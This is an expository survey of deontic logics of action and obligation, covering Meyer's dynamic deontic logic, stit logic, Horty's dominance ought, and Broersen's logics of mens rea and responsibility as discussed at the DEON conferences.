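# Logics of agency and obligation at the DEON conferences: Horty, Broersen and the deontic logic of action

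## How can a logic of obligation represent what an agent does?

Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about obligation, permission and prohibition. It became a field in 1951, when the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright built a symbolic system on an analogy between obligation and necessity that medieval logicians had already noticed. Obligations usually require someone to do something, but the simplest deontic logics have no symbols for the person or the action.

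Since the 1980s logicians have tried two ways of representing what an agent does in a logic of obligation. Dynamic deontic logic has names for actions, while stit logic (short for "sees to it that") has names for agents and describes the outcomes that their choices guarantee. John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, and Jan Broersen, a logician at Utrecht University, built their accounts of obligation and responsibility on stit. Horty set his out in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), a monograph published by Oxford University Press.

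Both approaches try to improve on standard deontic logic, which adds one symbol, O, to ordinary propositional logic. Op means that it is obligatory that p. By definition, p is forbidden when O¬p holds and permitted when it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the usual test for truth, which is that Op is true if p is true in every acceptable world. A world is acceptable from the standpoint of this one if everything obligatory here holds there. There is always at least one acceptable world, so Op and O¬p are never true together.

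Let p be "the door is shut". Op is true exactly when the door is shut in every acceptable world. "It ought to be that the door is shut" does not specify who must shut it. The world is as it ought to be whether a draught blows the door shut or a person pushes it shut.

Much of the work on this problem has been presented at DEON, the International Conference on Deontic Logic and Normative Systems. Hackl's *Call for Bids* (2025) traces the biennial series to 1991 and to founders who were mostly computer scientists; philosophers, legal theorists and linguists now attend as well. The community is small, and *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues 2023), the proceedings of the sixteenth meeting, contains seventeen full papers and lists Broersen and Horty as chair and vice chair of the steering committee. The special theme of DEON 2025, held in Vienna, was Normative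 AI, which concerns how to ensure that AI systems make morally, legally and socially acceptable decisions. The next meeting will be in Hangzhou from 29 June to 1 July 2027, on the theme of normativity under uncertainty. According to PhilEvents' *18th International Conference on Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, the organisers ask how to formalise obligation, permission, responsibility and blame when agents have incomplete or conflicting information.

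One modest way to show who has an obligation is to add the agent's name to the obligation operator. Stef Frijters does this in the volume of Maranhão and colleagues, where Oₐφ means that a has an obligation that φ. This shows who is at fault if the door stays open, but not what a has to do, because φ may be a state of affairs that comes about without any action by a. To represent what a has to do, the logic needs actions or choices.

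### Dynamic deontic logic

Dynamic logic began as a logic of computer programs. Its basic formula, [α]φ, means that φ is true after every possible execution of α, while ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one. In this logic, an action is a set of transitions from one state of the world to another. Simple actions combine into complex ones: α;β is α followed by β, α+β is a choice between them, and not-α is refraining from α.

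In 1988 the computer scientist John-Jules Meyer turned this into a logic of obligation. He borrowed a device from Alan Ross Anderson, the violation constant V, a proposition that is true in states where someone has broken a norm. Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, a retrospective from 2019, restates the definitions:

- α is forbidden when [α]V is true, so that every way of doing α ends in a violation.
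- α is permitted when [α]V is false, so that at least one way of doing α ends without a violation.
- α is obligatory when [not-α]V is true, so that refraining from α always ends in a violation.

Suppose that Ann has promised to post a letter today, and that she can do just one of three things with it: post it, burn it or put it in a drawer. Posting it leads to a state where V is false, so posting is permitted. Burning it and putting it in a drawer both lead to states where V is true, so both are forbidden. Since these are the only ways of not posting the letter, posting it is also obligatory.

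The reason for putting actions in the language becomes clear when somebody fails to do what she should. Suppose Ann ought to post the letter. If she posts it, she ought not to phone the addressee, because the letter is a surprise. If she does not post it, she ought to phone. In fact, she does not post it. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic cannot adequately represent a set of sentences with this form. Let p stand for "Ann posts the letter" and q for "Ann phones". Then Op and O(p → ¬q) imply O¬q, while ¬p and ¬p → Oq imply Oq. Standard deontic logic does not allow both O¬q and Oq, although the story is coherent. Canavotto (2020) explains in *Where Responsibility Takes You* that other ways of writing the two conditionals avoid the contradiction only by making one of the four sentences follow from another.

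In Meyer's logic the first three sentences become O(post), [post]F(phone) and [not-post]O(phone), with F for "forbidden". These formulas are consistent because the duty to phone holds in the state that Ann reaches by not posting, while the duty to post holds in the state before it.

### Two troubles with the definitions

The first trouble is an old one, which Alf Ross raised about imperatives in 1941. Ann's obligation to post the letter yields an obligation to post it or burn it. To refrain from "post or burn" is to do neither, which leaves only the drawer, and the drawer leads to V. So O(post+burn) is true. The derivation works for any two actions, because every way of doing neither α nor β is also a way of not doing α. (Standard deontic logic has the same feature: Op implies O(p or q).)

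Burning the letter is still forbidden in the model where the formula holds. Pasotti (2015), in *Chisholm's Paradox in Action Deontic Logics*, attributes the oddity to the English word "or", which suggests that the listener may choose. On that diagnosis, the theorem is harmless and the translation is at fault. But people do give others free choices, and a logic of norms ought to have a formula for them.

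Meyer describes a stronger permission that would work here. An action α is strongly permitted when [α]¬V is true, meaning that every way of doing α avoids a violation. A strong permission to post or burn then requires that neither leads to a violation. But a strong permission to fire a gun also implies a strong permission to fire it while aiming at the president, since that is one way of firing it. Frank Dignum, Meyer and Roel Wieringa dealt with this by stating which accompanying actions are under consideration. Van der Meyden, in *The Dynamic Logic of Permission*, instead gave a single logic with both free choice permission and the weaker kind, which is only a lack of prohibition, and proved its axioms complete.

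The second trouble seems to me more serious for the definitions themselves, because here the formula is wrong and not just its English rendering.

A sequence α;β is permitted when ⟨α⟩⟨β⟩¬V is true, that is, when some way of doing α and then β ends in a state without a violation, even if the state in between has one. Meyer's example is killing the president and then opening a door. If the killing leads to a state where V is true, and opening the door then leads to one where V is false, the killing is forbidden but the sequence is permitted.

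The problem remains even if we rule out models in which opening a door wipes out a murder. In the example of Ann's letter, she has not posted it, so V is true, and she now ought to phone. If phoning makes V false again, then "don't post, then phone" ends without a violation and counts as permitted, although she promised to post. If phoning leaves V true, then it is forbidden and obligatory at the same time.

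Making V permanent does not solve the problem. Pasotti discusses this rule under the name "no pardon": once a violation has occurred, V stays true forever. V then holds after the killing whatever the agent does next, as it should. But every later action now leads to V, and so does refraining from it. This makes every later action both forbidden and obligatory, so the logic cannot guide anyone who has already committed a violation.

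Albert Anglberger argued in 2008 that Meyer's system has much the same defect even without that rule. In Meyer's algebra of actions, a stands for any course of events that begins with a, so a is equal to "a, or a followed by b". Substituting one for the other shows that if a is forbidden, then a;b (a followed by b) is forbidden too, for any b. Nothing would therefore be permitted after a forbidden action. If we add the reasonable principle that in every state one may either do a given action or refrain from it, it follows that nobody can ever perform a forbidden action, so no possible action is forbidden.

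Canavotto accepts the derivation. Meyer rejects it, arguing that his system never allowed the substitution. The system checks for violations only at the end of the steps that an action term specifies, so a and "a, or a followed by b" are not interchangeable. The defence works, but some ordinary principles of dynamic logic then fail. "Do a or don't" specifies no step, so its result is the present state, and the usual rule that [α+β]φ is equivalent to [α]φ and [β]φ together fails without special restrictions. Later authors have often preferred to allow negation only on simple actions.

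### Repairing the judgement of sequences

Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa proposed in 1994 to compare the state before an action with the state after it. An action is a deterioration if it leads from no violation to a violation, and an improvement if it leads from a violation to none. If each norm has its own violation constant, Ann's phone call can fulfil the duty to phone while the violation from the broken promise remains.

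Van der Meyden judged transitions rather than states. In his models, permitted transitions are "green", and a run is green only if every transition in it is green. The killing is not a green transition, so no run that contains it is green, whatever happens to the door. Marek Sergot and Robert Craven later coloured both states and transitions, and required that a green transition from a green state always lead to a green state. Any transition from a green state to a red one must therefore be red.

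Fengkui Ju and Karl Nygren, in Maranhão and colleagues' volume, object that even this is too local. It is commonly forbidden to drink and then drive, but not to drive and then drink, and colouring each action in isolation will not capture that difference. They also borrow a case in which a father, Kwame, may give each of his twin daughters between £0 and £10 in weekly pocket money. He gives one £1 and the other £10, which is unacceptable even though each gift is acceptable on its own.

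Ju and Nygren judge whole paths, which are finite sequences of states. One relation links each past path to its legal continuations, and another links it to its illegal ones. Driving can then be illegal after drinking and legal otherwise. The basic system does not specify how the status of a path depends on its parts, so it does not by itself make it illegal to kill the president and then open the door. An added constraint, that every extension of an illegal path is illegal, rules this sequence out. Ju and Nygren call the resulting principle "excluded Robin Hood": if it is forbidden to take money from the rich, it is also forbidden to take it and then give it to the poor. A further constraint, that no path is both legal and illegal, ensures that such a sequence is not also permitted.

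This repair is the most flexible but the least finished. Ju and Nygren prove that their basic axioms are complete and extend the proof to eight of the twelve principles they study. Their method does not cover the other four, which include excluded Robin Hood. They also leave out obligation, because it is hard to define omitting a sequence of actions.

### Stit logic

Stit, which Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced in the 1980s, instead treats acting as narrowing down the future. It represents time as a tree that branches towards the future. Each point in the tree is a moment, and each complete path through it is a history. At each moment, an agent's choices are sets of histories. The agent selects one set but doesn't control which history in it comes about.

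For example, Ann is standing beside an open door, and four histories branch upwards from this moment. In h1 she pushes the door and a draught makes it bang shut. In h2 she pushes it, there is no draught, and it closes quietly. In h3 she walks on and the draught slams it shut. In h4 she walks on and it stays open. Ann has two choices, which are pushing, represented by the set {h1, h2}, and walking on, represented by {h3, h4}.

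Whether a sentence about the future is true depends on the history as well as the moment, so stit evaluates every formula at a moment and a history together. Canavotto gives the two standard operators. The first, cstit, is named after the philosopher Brian Chellas. [Ann cstit]φ is true on a history if φ is true on every history in the choice Ann makes there, which means her choice guarantees φ. "The door will be shut" is true on h1, h2 and h3, but not on h4. On h1 and h2 Ann sees to it that the door is shut, because it ends up shut on both histories in her choice. On h3 the door also ends up shut, but Ann does not see to it, because her choice there also contains h4. Standard deontic logic could not distinguish between the door ending up shut and Ann seeing to it.

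Under cstit, Ann sees to anything that is true on every history through the moment. "The door was open a moment ago" is true on all four histories, so by the definition she sees to it. The deliberative operator, dstit, excludes such cases. [Ann dstit]φ is true when [Ann cstit]φ is true and φ is false on at least one history through the moment, which means φ was not inevitable. Ann still sees to the door's being shut, because it is not shut on h4, but she no longer sees to its having been open.

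The same tree also represents ability. Ann is able to see to it that the door is shut because one of her choices guarantees it. The door can close quietly, as it does on h2, but she is not able to see to it that this happens because pushing may also lead to h1.

Now suppose that Bob controls the draught. He can open a window, which selects {h1, h3}, or leave it closed, which selects {h2, h4}. Each of Ann's choices overlaps with each of Bob's in exactly one history. More generally, stit requires the choices of different agents at a moment to be independent, which means that any combination of one choice per agent leaves at least one history open. No agent can therefore remove an option that another has at that moment. Ann and Bob can together guarantee the quiet closing if she pushes and he leaves the window closed, but neither can guarantee it alone.

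Independence is a strong assumption, and Canavotto makes a good case against relying on it everywhere. In one example, Alice shoots Dan dead while Beth, who could have knocked Alice's arm aside, freezes. In the simplest stit model, the agents' choices are independent, so Alice's choice to shoot includes a history on which Beth intervenes and Dan lives. Alice therefore did not see to it that Dan died. This is implausible, because she caused his death even though she did not guarantee it. One can reply that the model is too coarse and that Alice had some way of shooting that Beth could not have stopped, but that changes the story. Canavotto instead adds causal notions to stit.

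### What each approach can express

Dynamic logic can express how somebody does something. It can distinguish pushing the door from kicking it, put one action after another, and repeat an action. In plain stit a choice is a single unlabelled event at a single moment, so a formula can't record that Ann shut the door by pushing it, or that she did the same kind of thing yesterday. The rule about drinking and then driving needs names for the two actions and an order between them.

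Dynamic logic has no formula for what actually happens. The formula [push]shut means that the door will be shut if somebody pushes it, which can be true even when nobody does. Meyer's system therefore cannot express the fourth sentence of Chisholm's set, that Ann does not post the letter. One can add agents by pairing each action with a name, but one then needs further conditions to prevent one agent's action from ruling out another's. Stit can express both who acts and what actually happens. On h2 Ann sees to it that the door is shut, and on h3 she does not, though it still shuts. Several logicians, including Horty and Broersen, have since added action types to stit to combine the two approaches.

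## What ought an agent to do when it cannot control or know the outcome?

A stit tree represents what an agent can guarantee, but not what she should do. Horty derives obligations from it by assigning each history a numerical value that is the same for all agents. At a given moment, it ought to be that p if p is true on all the best histories through that moment. This is standard deontic logic, with the best of the histories still open in place of the acceptable worlds.

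That definition covers the ought-to-be. On an older view, associated with Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm, the ought-to-do derives from the ought-to-be, because "Ann ought to shut the door" means the same as "it ought to be that Ann shuts the door".

Horty uses stit to answer an old objection to this view. Peter Geach had pointed out that Fred dances with Ginger exactly when Ginger dances with Fred, so the view seems to imply that if Fred has a duty to dance with Ginger, she has a duty to dance with him. As Paul McNamara explains in his review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, Horty replied that "Fred sees to it that they dance" and "Ginger sees to it that they dance" are different statements, and one can be true without the other. McNamara finds the reply odd because it takes two people to dance together, so neither should be able to guarantee it alone.

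The view also accounts for second-best duties. *Session 10* (2019), a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, describes a woman who ought to fly to her aunt, or phone her if she does not go. She flies on the best history, but once she has stayed at home, the best remaining history is one on which she phones.

### The gambling case

Horty rejected the older view because of an example about a gamble. Ann has $5 and can bet it on a coin toss. The value of a history is the money she has at the end. If she gambles, she may win, which gives a history worth 10, or lose, which gives one worth 0. If she refrains, she keeps her $5, and the history is worth 5.

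Ann gambles in the best history, which is worth 10. So it ought to be that Ann gambles, and on the older view this means that Ann ought to gamble. Bartha (2002), in his review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, finds it doubly strange that this follows whatever the odds are. Ann would have the same duty even if her chance of winning were one in a million. The older view requires her to do her part in the best history, although she cannot choose which history occurs.

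Bartha also notices a flaw in the example. The bookmaker loses what Ann wins, so if both people count equally, all the outcomes are equally good. He suggests replacing the bet with a decision to allow research that might bring either cheap energy or a nuclear disaster, which restores the argument.

McNamara raises the deeper difficulty that the argument relies on the principle that if something ought to be, whatever it necessitates ought to be as well. Ann cannot win without gambling, so if she ought to win, she ought to gamble. Many logicians doubt this principle because of the paradoxes it causes. Someone who rejects it could keep the older view and deny that Ann ought to gamble, but they would need another definition of the ought-to-be, because the principle follows from defining it by the best histories.

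### The dominance ought

Horty's own definition, which he published in 1996 and developed in the book, ranks choices instead of histories. When an agent has finitely many choices, it works as follows:

1. List the cases. Each case is one combination of choices that all the other agents could make at that moment.
2. Compare the agent's choices within each case. One choice is at least as good as another there if every history it leaves open is at least as valuable as every history the other leaves open.
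3. Say that one choice dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and the reverse is not true.
4. Discard every choice that some other choice dominates.
5. The agent ought to see to it that φ if every remaining choice guarantees φ.

In the gambling example nobody else is acting, so there is only one case to consider. Gambling may bring 10 or 0, while refraining brings 5, so neither choice is at least as good as the other. Both choices remain, and Ann has no duty to gamble or to refrain. The result is the same if Bob decides how the coin lands while Ann is choosing, because gambling is then better if he picks one side and worse if he picks the other.

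With infinitely many choices, step 4 may discard all of them. Suppose Ann can name any whole number and receives that many dollars. Every number is worse than the next. Horty's general definition therefore requires that each choice that fails to guarantee φ be worse than some choice that guarantees it, and that every choice at least as good as that better one also guarantee φ. Under this definition, Ann ought to name a number above a thousand, but there is no particular number she ought to name.

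The dominance ought does impose duties in less extreme cases. In an example from *Session 10*, a student decides whether to study while an administrator decides who will examine her. Suppose the values are these:

| | Hard examiner | Easy examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 4 | 8 |
| Slack | 1 | 6 |

Studying is better than slacking with either examiner, by 4 to 1 with the hard one and by 8 to 6 with the easy one. Studying therefore dominates slacking, and the student ought to study. A comparison that ignored the cases would find no dominance, because slacking with the easy examiner is better than studying with the hard one.

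This reasoning works only if the student's choice does not affect which case she is in. *Session 10* takes a counterexample from Horty. Studying is worth 4 if she passes and 0 if she fails, while slacking is worth 6 if she passes and 2 if she fails. If we treat passing and failing as the cases, slacking is better by 2 in both. But studying makes her more likely to pass. If she passes 80% of the time when she studies and 10% of the time when she slacks, studying is worth 3.2 on average and slacking 2.4.

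Horty's definition avoids this mistake because its cases are the choices of other agents, which are independent of the student's choice. This example has just one case and neither option dominates, so the student has no duty either way.

Newcomb's problem is harder because the cases are correlated with the choice but not caused by it. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put €1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take an open box containing €1,000. Taking only the closed box yields €900,000 on average, and taking both yields €101,000. But the prediction was made before you choose, so whatever is in the closed box, you get €1,000 more by taking both. The dominance ought therefore requires taking both. *Session 10* leaves open which kind of reasoning to trust.

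If only other agents' choices count as cases, the student loses her duty to study when the university draws the examiner by lot instead of letting the administrator choose, even though nothing that matters to her has changed. One can fix this by treating a simultaneous lottery as if it were another agent.

### Duties of groups

The same definition applies to a group if we treat each combination of its members' choices as one choice. *Session 10* gives the example of Rick and Morty, who are organising a party and would like both A and B to come. Each can invite one guest or do nothing:

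| | Morty invites A | Morty invites B | Morty does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rick invites A | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Rick invites B | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Rick does nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For Rick, either invitation dominates doing nothing, but neither invitation dominates the other. So he ought to invite A or B, but he has no duty to invite either one in particular. Morty is in the same position. For the pair, the two combinations worth 10 dominate all the others, and both include an invitation to each guest. So the group ought to see to it that A and B are both invited. Neither man has this duty individually, since neither can guarantee the result. If both invite A, the group fails in its duty even though each man has done what he ought to do.

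A group can also do its duty while every member fails in theirs. Suppose the host is satisfied if at least one of them brings wine, or if Rick brings snacks and Morty brings beer. Each man ought to bring wine, because that satisfies the host whatever the other does. If Rick brings snacks and Morty brings beer, they satisfy the host together, but neither has done what he ought to do.

These results depend on judging a choice against everything the others might do. Horty also studies "orthodox" act utilitarianism, which judges a choice by what the others actually do. On that theory, if Morty brings beer, Rick's snacks are as good as wine. Bartha reports Horty's proof that, on the orthodox theory, when a group chooses optimally, so does each of its members. He objects that this leaves no room for the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best individually by making a choice that is bad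 for both together. The dilemma is ruled out because each history has the same value for everyone, and Bartha would let values differ between agents.

### Does the account require too little?

Even if Ann has a 99% chance of winning her bet, the dominance ought does not require her to gamble. McNamara makes a similar objection without using numbers. Suppose you have to keep an appointment and can get there only by driving. At every junction another driver could run the lights and kill you, in which case staying at home would have been better. Driving therefore does not dominate staying at home, and on this account you have no duty to keep the appointment. Many ordinary duties would disappear in the same way.

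Horty replies that probabilities are often unavailable or meaningless, especially for the choices of other agents. He wanted a theory of what to do that doesn't rely on probabilities. McNamara accepts the theory for someone who has no idea what others will do, but drivers usually have some idea.

One can also treat the dominance ought as a minimum. Any rule that never recommends a dominated choice preserves all the duties that the dominance ought yields and may add more. Under a rule that maximises the worst outcome, Ann ought to keep her $5, while under one that maximises expected value, she ought to gamble if she has a 99% chance of winning. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) develops an ought of the second kind. This reply defends the duties that Horty's definition yields, but not the definition's implication that you have no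 duty to keep the appointment.

### Duties to bring about the inevitable

Horty's definition also implies duties that nobody could fail to fulfil. In the earlier example, whatever Ann chooses, she sees to it that the door was open a moment ago, so by this definition she ought to see to it.

Horty's logic satisfies the principle that ought implies can, because one of Ann's choices guarantees whatever she ought to see to. But this is a weak sense of "can". *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, DEON 2020) collects ten readings of the principle from the philosophical literature. In its notation, ⊗φ means that φ ought to be the case for agent i, [i]φ means that i sees to it that φ, and ◇φ means that φ is true on at least one history through the moment.

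| Reading of "can" | If φ is obligatory for i, then | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | ¬φ is not obligatory for i as well | ¬⊗¬φ |
| Actual possibility | φ can come true | ◇φ |
| Ability | i can guarantee φ | ◇[i]φ |
| Violability | φ can fail to come true | ◇¬φ |
| Refrainability | i can refrain from seeing to φ | ◇[i]¬[i]φ |
| Opportunity | φ can come true and can fail to | ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ |
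| Ability and opportunity | i can guarantee φ, and φ can fail | ◇[i]φ ∧ ◇¬φ |
| Control | i can guarantee φ and can guarantee ¬φ | ◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ |
| Normative possibility | it ought to be possible that φ | ⊗◇φ |
| Normative ability | i ought to be able to guarantee φ | ⊗◇[i]φ |

Horty's logic satisfies the ability reading, the two possibility readings above it and the two normative readings at the bottom. The other five require that φ could be false, so Ann's duty about the door's past violates all five.

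Van Berkel and Lyon also work out which readings imply others. The ability reading implies the logical possibility and actual possibility readings, but the normative ability reading is independent of all three. They show independence by searching for a proof and, when the search fails, constructing a counterexample from the failed attempt.

They repair this by adding a condition to the ought, much as dstit adds one to cstit. A weak deliberative obligation requires φ and adds that φ could be false. This removes Ann's duty about the past and satisfies the readings from violability to ability and opportunity. A strong deliberative obligation adds that the agent can guarantee that φ is false, as the control reading requires.

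The control reading seems too strong. Suppose Ann ought to shut a door. She can guarantee that it shuts by pushing it, but she cannot guarantee that it stays open, because a draught may shut it after she walks on. On the control reading she has no duty to shut the door, because she can guarantee only one of the two outcomes. But the chance of a draught does not excuse her for walking on.

The weak version is better, but it gives up the standard inference from a duty to see to two things together to a duty to see to each. For example, Ann can have a duty to see to it that the door is shut and was open a moment ago, without having a duty to see to it that the door was open a moment ago. Van Berkel and Lyon concede that building the condition into the definition may look ad hoc.

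McNamara argues that what ought to be need not even be actually possible. For example, it is settled that some children will die of starvation, yet this ought not to be so. Horty's logic cannot express this, because it selects the best histories only from those still open. Van Berkel and Lyon's weakest logic can, because its ideal worlds may lie outside the open histories.

### The hidden coin

So far Ann has not known the outcome because it was still open. Horty devised three puzzles in which the outcome is already settled but she does not know it. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2019) presents these puzzles with payoffs.

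Bob places a coin on a table and covers it. Ann can then bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet wins €10, a wrong one wins nothing, and refraining wins €5.

Bob has already chosen, so Ann's options are no longer compared across his possible choices. If the coin is heads up, betting on heads dominates her other options, so she ought to bet on heads. If it is tails up, she ought to bet on tails. Either way, she ought to gamble. Stit represents knowledge by linking the situations an agent cannot tell apart, and the agent knows whatever is true in all of them. So Ann knows that she ought to gamble, even though she does not know which bet wins and could have €5 for certain by not gambling. Horty removed this duty from the original gambling case, but it arises again here merely because the coin landed before Ann chose.

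The other two puzzles change only the payoff for refraining. If it is €10, refraining is the sensible choice, since it guarantees as much as a winning bet pays. But no action dominates the correct bet, so Ann has no duty to refrain. If refraining pays nothing, Ann ought to win in both situations and knows that she ought to, but she doesn't know which bet will win.

Horty's solution uses action types, which *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit 2017) added to stit to define an epistemic sense of agency. Betting on heads is the same action type whether the coin is heads up or tails up, and Ann can select it without knowing which. In the epistemic sense, she sees to it that φ if the type she performs guarantees φ at every moment she cannot distinguish from the actual one.

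Horty then ranks the types across all those moments. Betting on heads pays 10 if the coin is heads up and 0 if it is tails up, betting on tails pays the reverse, and refraining pays 5 either way. No type dominates another, so Ann has no duty to gamble. If refraining pays 10 either way, it dominates both bets and she ought to refrain. If it pays 0 either way, both bets dominate it, so she ought to bet. She still has no duty to win, because neither bet guarantees winning.

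*Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca 2018) reaches the same verdicts on the three puzzles by distinguishing two oughts. The objective ought is Horty's original one, while the subjective ought compares choices in every situation that the agent cannot rule out. The paper's models represent what an agent cannot tell apart by linking moment-history pairs rather than whole moments. Ann can tell whether she is betting on heads or tails, but not whether the coin is heads up or tails up. Each choice at one moment therefore has a counterpart at the other, and one choice is subjectively better than another only if it, or its counterpart, is better at every moment she cannot rule out.

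On this account Ann does know that she objectively ought to gamble, but she has no subjective duty to do so, and it is the subjective ought that can guide her. Neither ought implies the other, since she has a subjective but no objective duty to refrain when refraining pays €10, and an objective but no subjective duty to win when it pays nothing. Whenever she has a subjective duty, she knows she has it and can knowingly fulfil it.

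Both solutions restrict what agents can know. In Horty's models knowledge attaches to moments, so the ordinary knowledge operator covers only what is already settled. It cannot express that Ann knows she is betting on heads rather than tails, so he needs a separate epistemic operator. Ann must also have the same action types available at any moments she cannot distinguish. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen report that nobody knows whether a finite set of axioms can capture the resulting logic.

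Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give a complete set of axioms for their logic, but under one axiom an agent knows only what her own action guarantees. Ann therefore cannot know what Bob is choosing at the same moment, even if he has told her. The completeness proof also uses models that give each history two values, one for each ought. They admit that this device has no philosophical motivation, though their solution to the puzzles does not need it.

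Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Without Action Types*, show that epistemic agency and ability do not require action types. Their example is an agent who has to pick a card from a face-down pack. She can pick the queen of diamonds, since it is one of the cards, but she cannot do so knowingly. They prove that any stit model with action types can be converted into one without them, in which epistemic agency becomes knowing that one sees to something. In the converted model, two situations are indistinguishable to the agent if they were indistinguishable in the original and she performs the same type of action in both. The converted model has no action types, but its indistinguishability relation still records which actions are of the same type for the agent.

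## When is an agent responsible for what it did?

Suppose Ann, a nurse, gives a patient penicillin and he has a serious allergic reaction. She ought to have seen to it that he came to no harm, and she failed. But whether she should be blamed also depends on whether she knew about the allergy, suspected it, or had no way of finding out. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, or mens rea, as well as a guilty act.

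Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, built a logic that represents these differences. (The journal version appeared in 2011.) He starts from five modes of acting in American criminal law, here in decreasing order of culpability:

- Purposefully: the harm is the agent's aim.
- Knowingly: the agent is certain that the harm will result.
- Recklessly: the agent knows of the risk and takes it.
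- Negligently: the agent is unaware of the risk, but a reasonable person would have been aware of it.
- Strict liability: the agent's state of mind is irrelevant.

Broersen leaves out the purposeful mode because his logic has no operator for intention.

### Broersen's logic of mens rea

In this logic, actions take effect in the next state. The formula [a xstit]φ means that agent a's present choice guarantees that φ is true in the next state. Broersen defines action this way because acting takes time, computer scientists usually model action this way, and the ordinary stit logic of groups has no finite set of axioms. The choices of all the agents together determine a single next state, so anything that depends on luck must count as the choice of a further agent, such as nature.

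Kₐφ means that agent a knows that φ. As in Broersen's later work on the hidden coin, an agent can know what she is doing as well as what is already the case. Kₐ[a xstit]φ means that she knowingly sees to it that φ. When people send an email, for example, they bring about most of its effects unknowingly.

For obligation, Broersen uses the violation constant V. The basic formula is □(¬[a xstit]φ → [a xstit]V), where □ means "on every history through the present state". Any choice that does not guarantee φ therefore guarantees a violation. Broersen obtains the other modes by changing the condition before the arrow. Let s be "the patient has no reaction":

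| Mode | Ann commits a violation if | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability (broad) | her choice does not guarantee s | ¬[a xstit]s |
| Strict liability (narrow) | her choice guarantees a reaction | [a xstit]¬s |
| Recklessly | she does not knowingly guarantee s | ¬Kₐ[a xstit]s |
| Intermediate | she knows that her choice does not guarantee s | Kₐ¬[a xstit]s |
| Knowingly | she knowingly guarantees a reaction | Kₐ[a xstit]¬s |

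The intermediate mode has no name in the penal code. Broersen found it by moving the negation sign.

Now suppose that Ann could have given a slower drug that is safe for everyone, but gives penicillin. Whether she commits a violation depends on the rule in force, the patient and what she knows:

| Rule | Does not know; he is allergic | Does not know; he is not allergic | Knows; reaction possible | Knows; reaction certain |
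|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability (broad) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Strict liability (narrow) | yes | no | no | yes |
| Recklessly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Intermediate | no | no | yes | yes |
| Knowingly | no | no | no | yes |

If Ann does not know whether the patient is allergic, she cannot rule out that penicillin is safe for him. She therefore does not know that her choice fails to guarantee s, so she does not violate the intermediate rule. She does violate the rule against recklessness, even if he is not allergic, because she still took the risk.

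The formula for recklessness covers too much. In Broersen's logic, anyone who does not know something knows that she does not know it. The logic therefore cannot represent a nurse who never thought of the possibility of an allergy. It also cannot excuse a nurse who read a chart that wrongly listed no allergies. She was certain that the drug was safe, but she did not know it, because the drug was not safe. She therefore breaks the rule against recklessness, although the penal code requires awareness of the risk. Broersen treats negligence as a kind of strict liability, because the agent's own knowledge is irrelevant to both.

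Broersen's account of the guilty act also creates a difficulty for strict liability. In his example, a man who does not know that he has a deadly infection sits next to someone on a train and infects him. He could have sat elsewhere, so he deliberately sees to the infection in the sense of dstit. Broersen denies that this is a guilty act, because the man did not know what he was doing, and adds knowledge to the definition of deliberate action. By that standard, Ann commits no guilty act if she does not know about the allergy, so there is no act for which she could be strictly liable. Broersen's formulas avoid this result only because they omit the knowledge requirement. The penal code has a narrower list of involuntary acts, which includes reflexes and movements during sleep but not giving an injection.

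None of the five formulas requires Ann to know the rule itself, which fits the maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse. Broersen also gives versions with Kₐ[a xstit]V after the arrow, for an agent who knows she is committing a violation.

### Three categories of responsibility

Broersen used the modes of mens rea to derive three categories of responsibility: causal, informational and motivational. In *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022) give each category an active form, for what an agent brings about, and a passive form, for what she fails to prevent. They return to ordinary stit, where [a]φ means that a sees to it that φ, and add an operator Iₐ for intention.

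| Category | Question | Active form | Passive form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Who brought φ about? | [a]φ | φ ∧ ¬[a]¬φ |
| Informational | Did the agent act knowingly? | Kₐ[a]φ | φ ∧ Kₐ¬[a]¬φ |
| Motivational | Did the agent act intentionally? | Iₐ[a]φ | φ ∧ Iₐ¬[a]¬φ |

The passive form of causal responsibility is too weak, because it makes every agent passively responsible for everything that happens. If φ is true, then nobody has seen to it that φ is false, so the second half of the formula adds nothing.

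Ramírez Abarca's doctoral thesis, *Logics of Responsibility* (2023), repairs this by requiring that the agent could have prevented φ. For causal responsibility, one of her choices must guarantee ¬φ, and for the other two categories she must have been able to guarantee it knowingly. He rightly calls the result lenient. In the version of the hidden coin example where refraining pays nothing, Ann knows that she will not win if she refrains. But she could not have knowingly guaranteed a win, because she did not know which bet was correct. She is therefore not informationally responsible for failing to win, although either bet would have given her a chance. Ramírez Abarca notes that anyone who wants a stricter account can weaken the condition.

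Ramírez Abarca's thesis includes a case close to Ann's. A doctor gives a patient an anaesthetic without knowing that he has just eaten, and he dies. She sees to his death, but neither knowingly nor intentionally, and Ramírez Abarca takes this as a good reason to excuse her.

An agent believes whatever she gives probability 1, and a belief can be false. If we replace knowledge with belief in the informational category, we can therefore distinguish a nurse who read the wrong chart and was sure that the drug was safe from one who had doubts.

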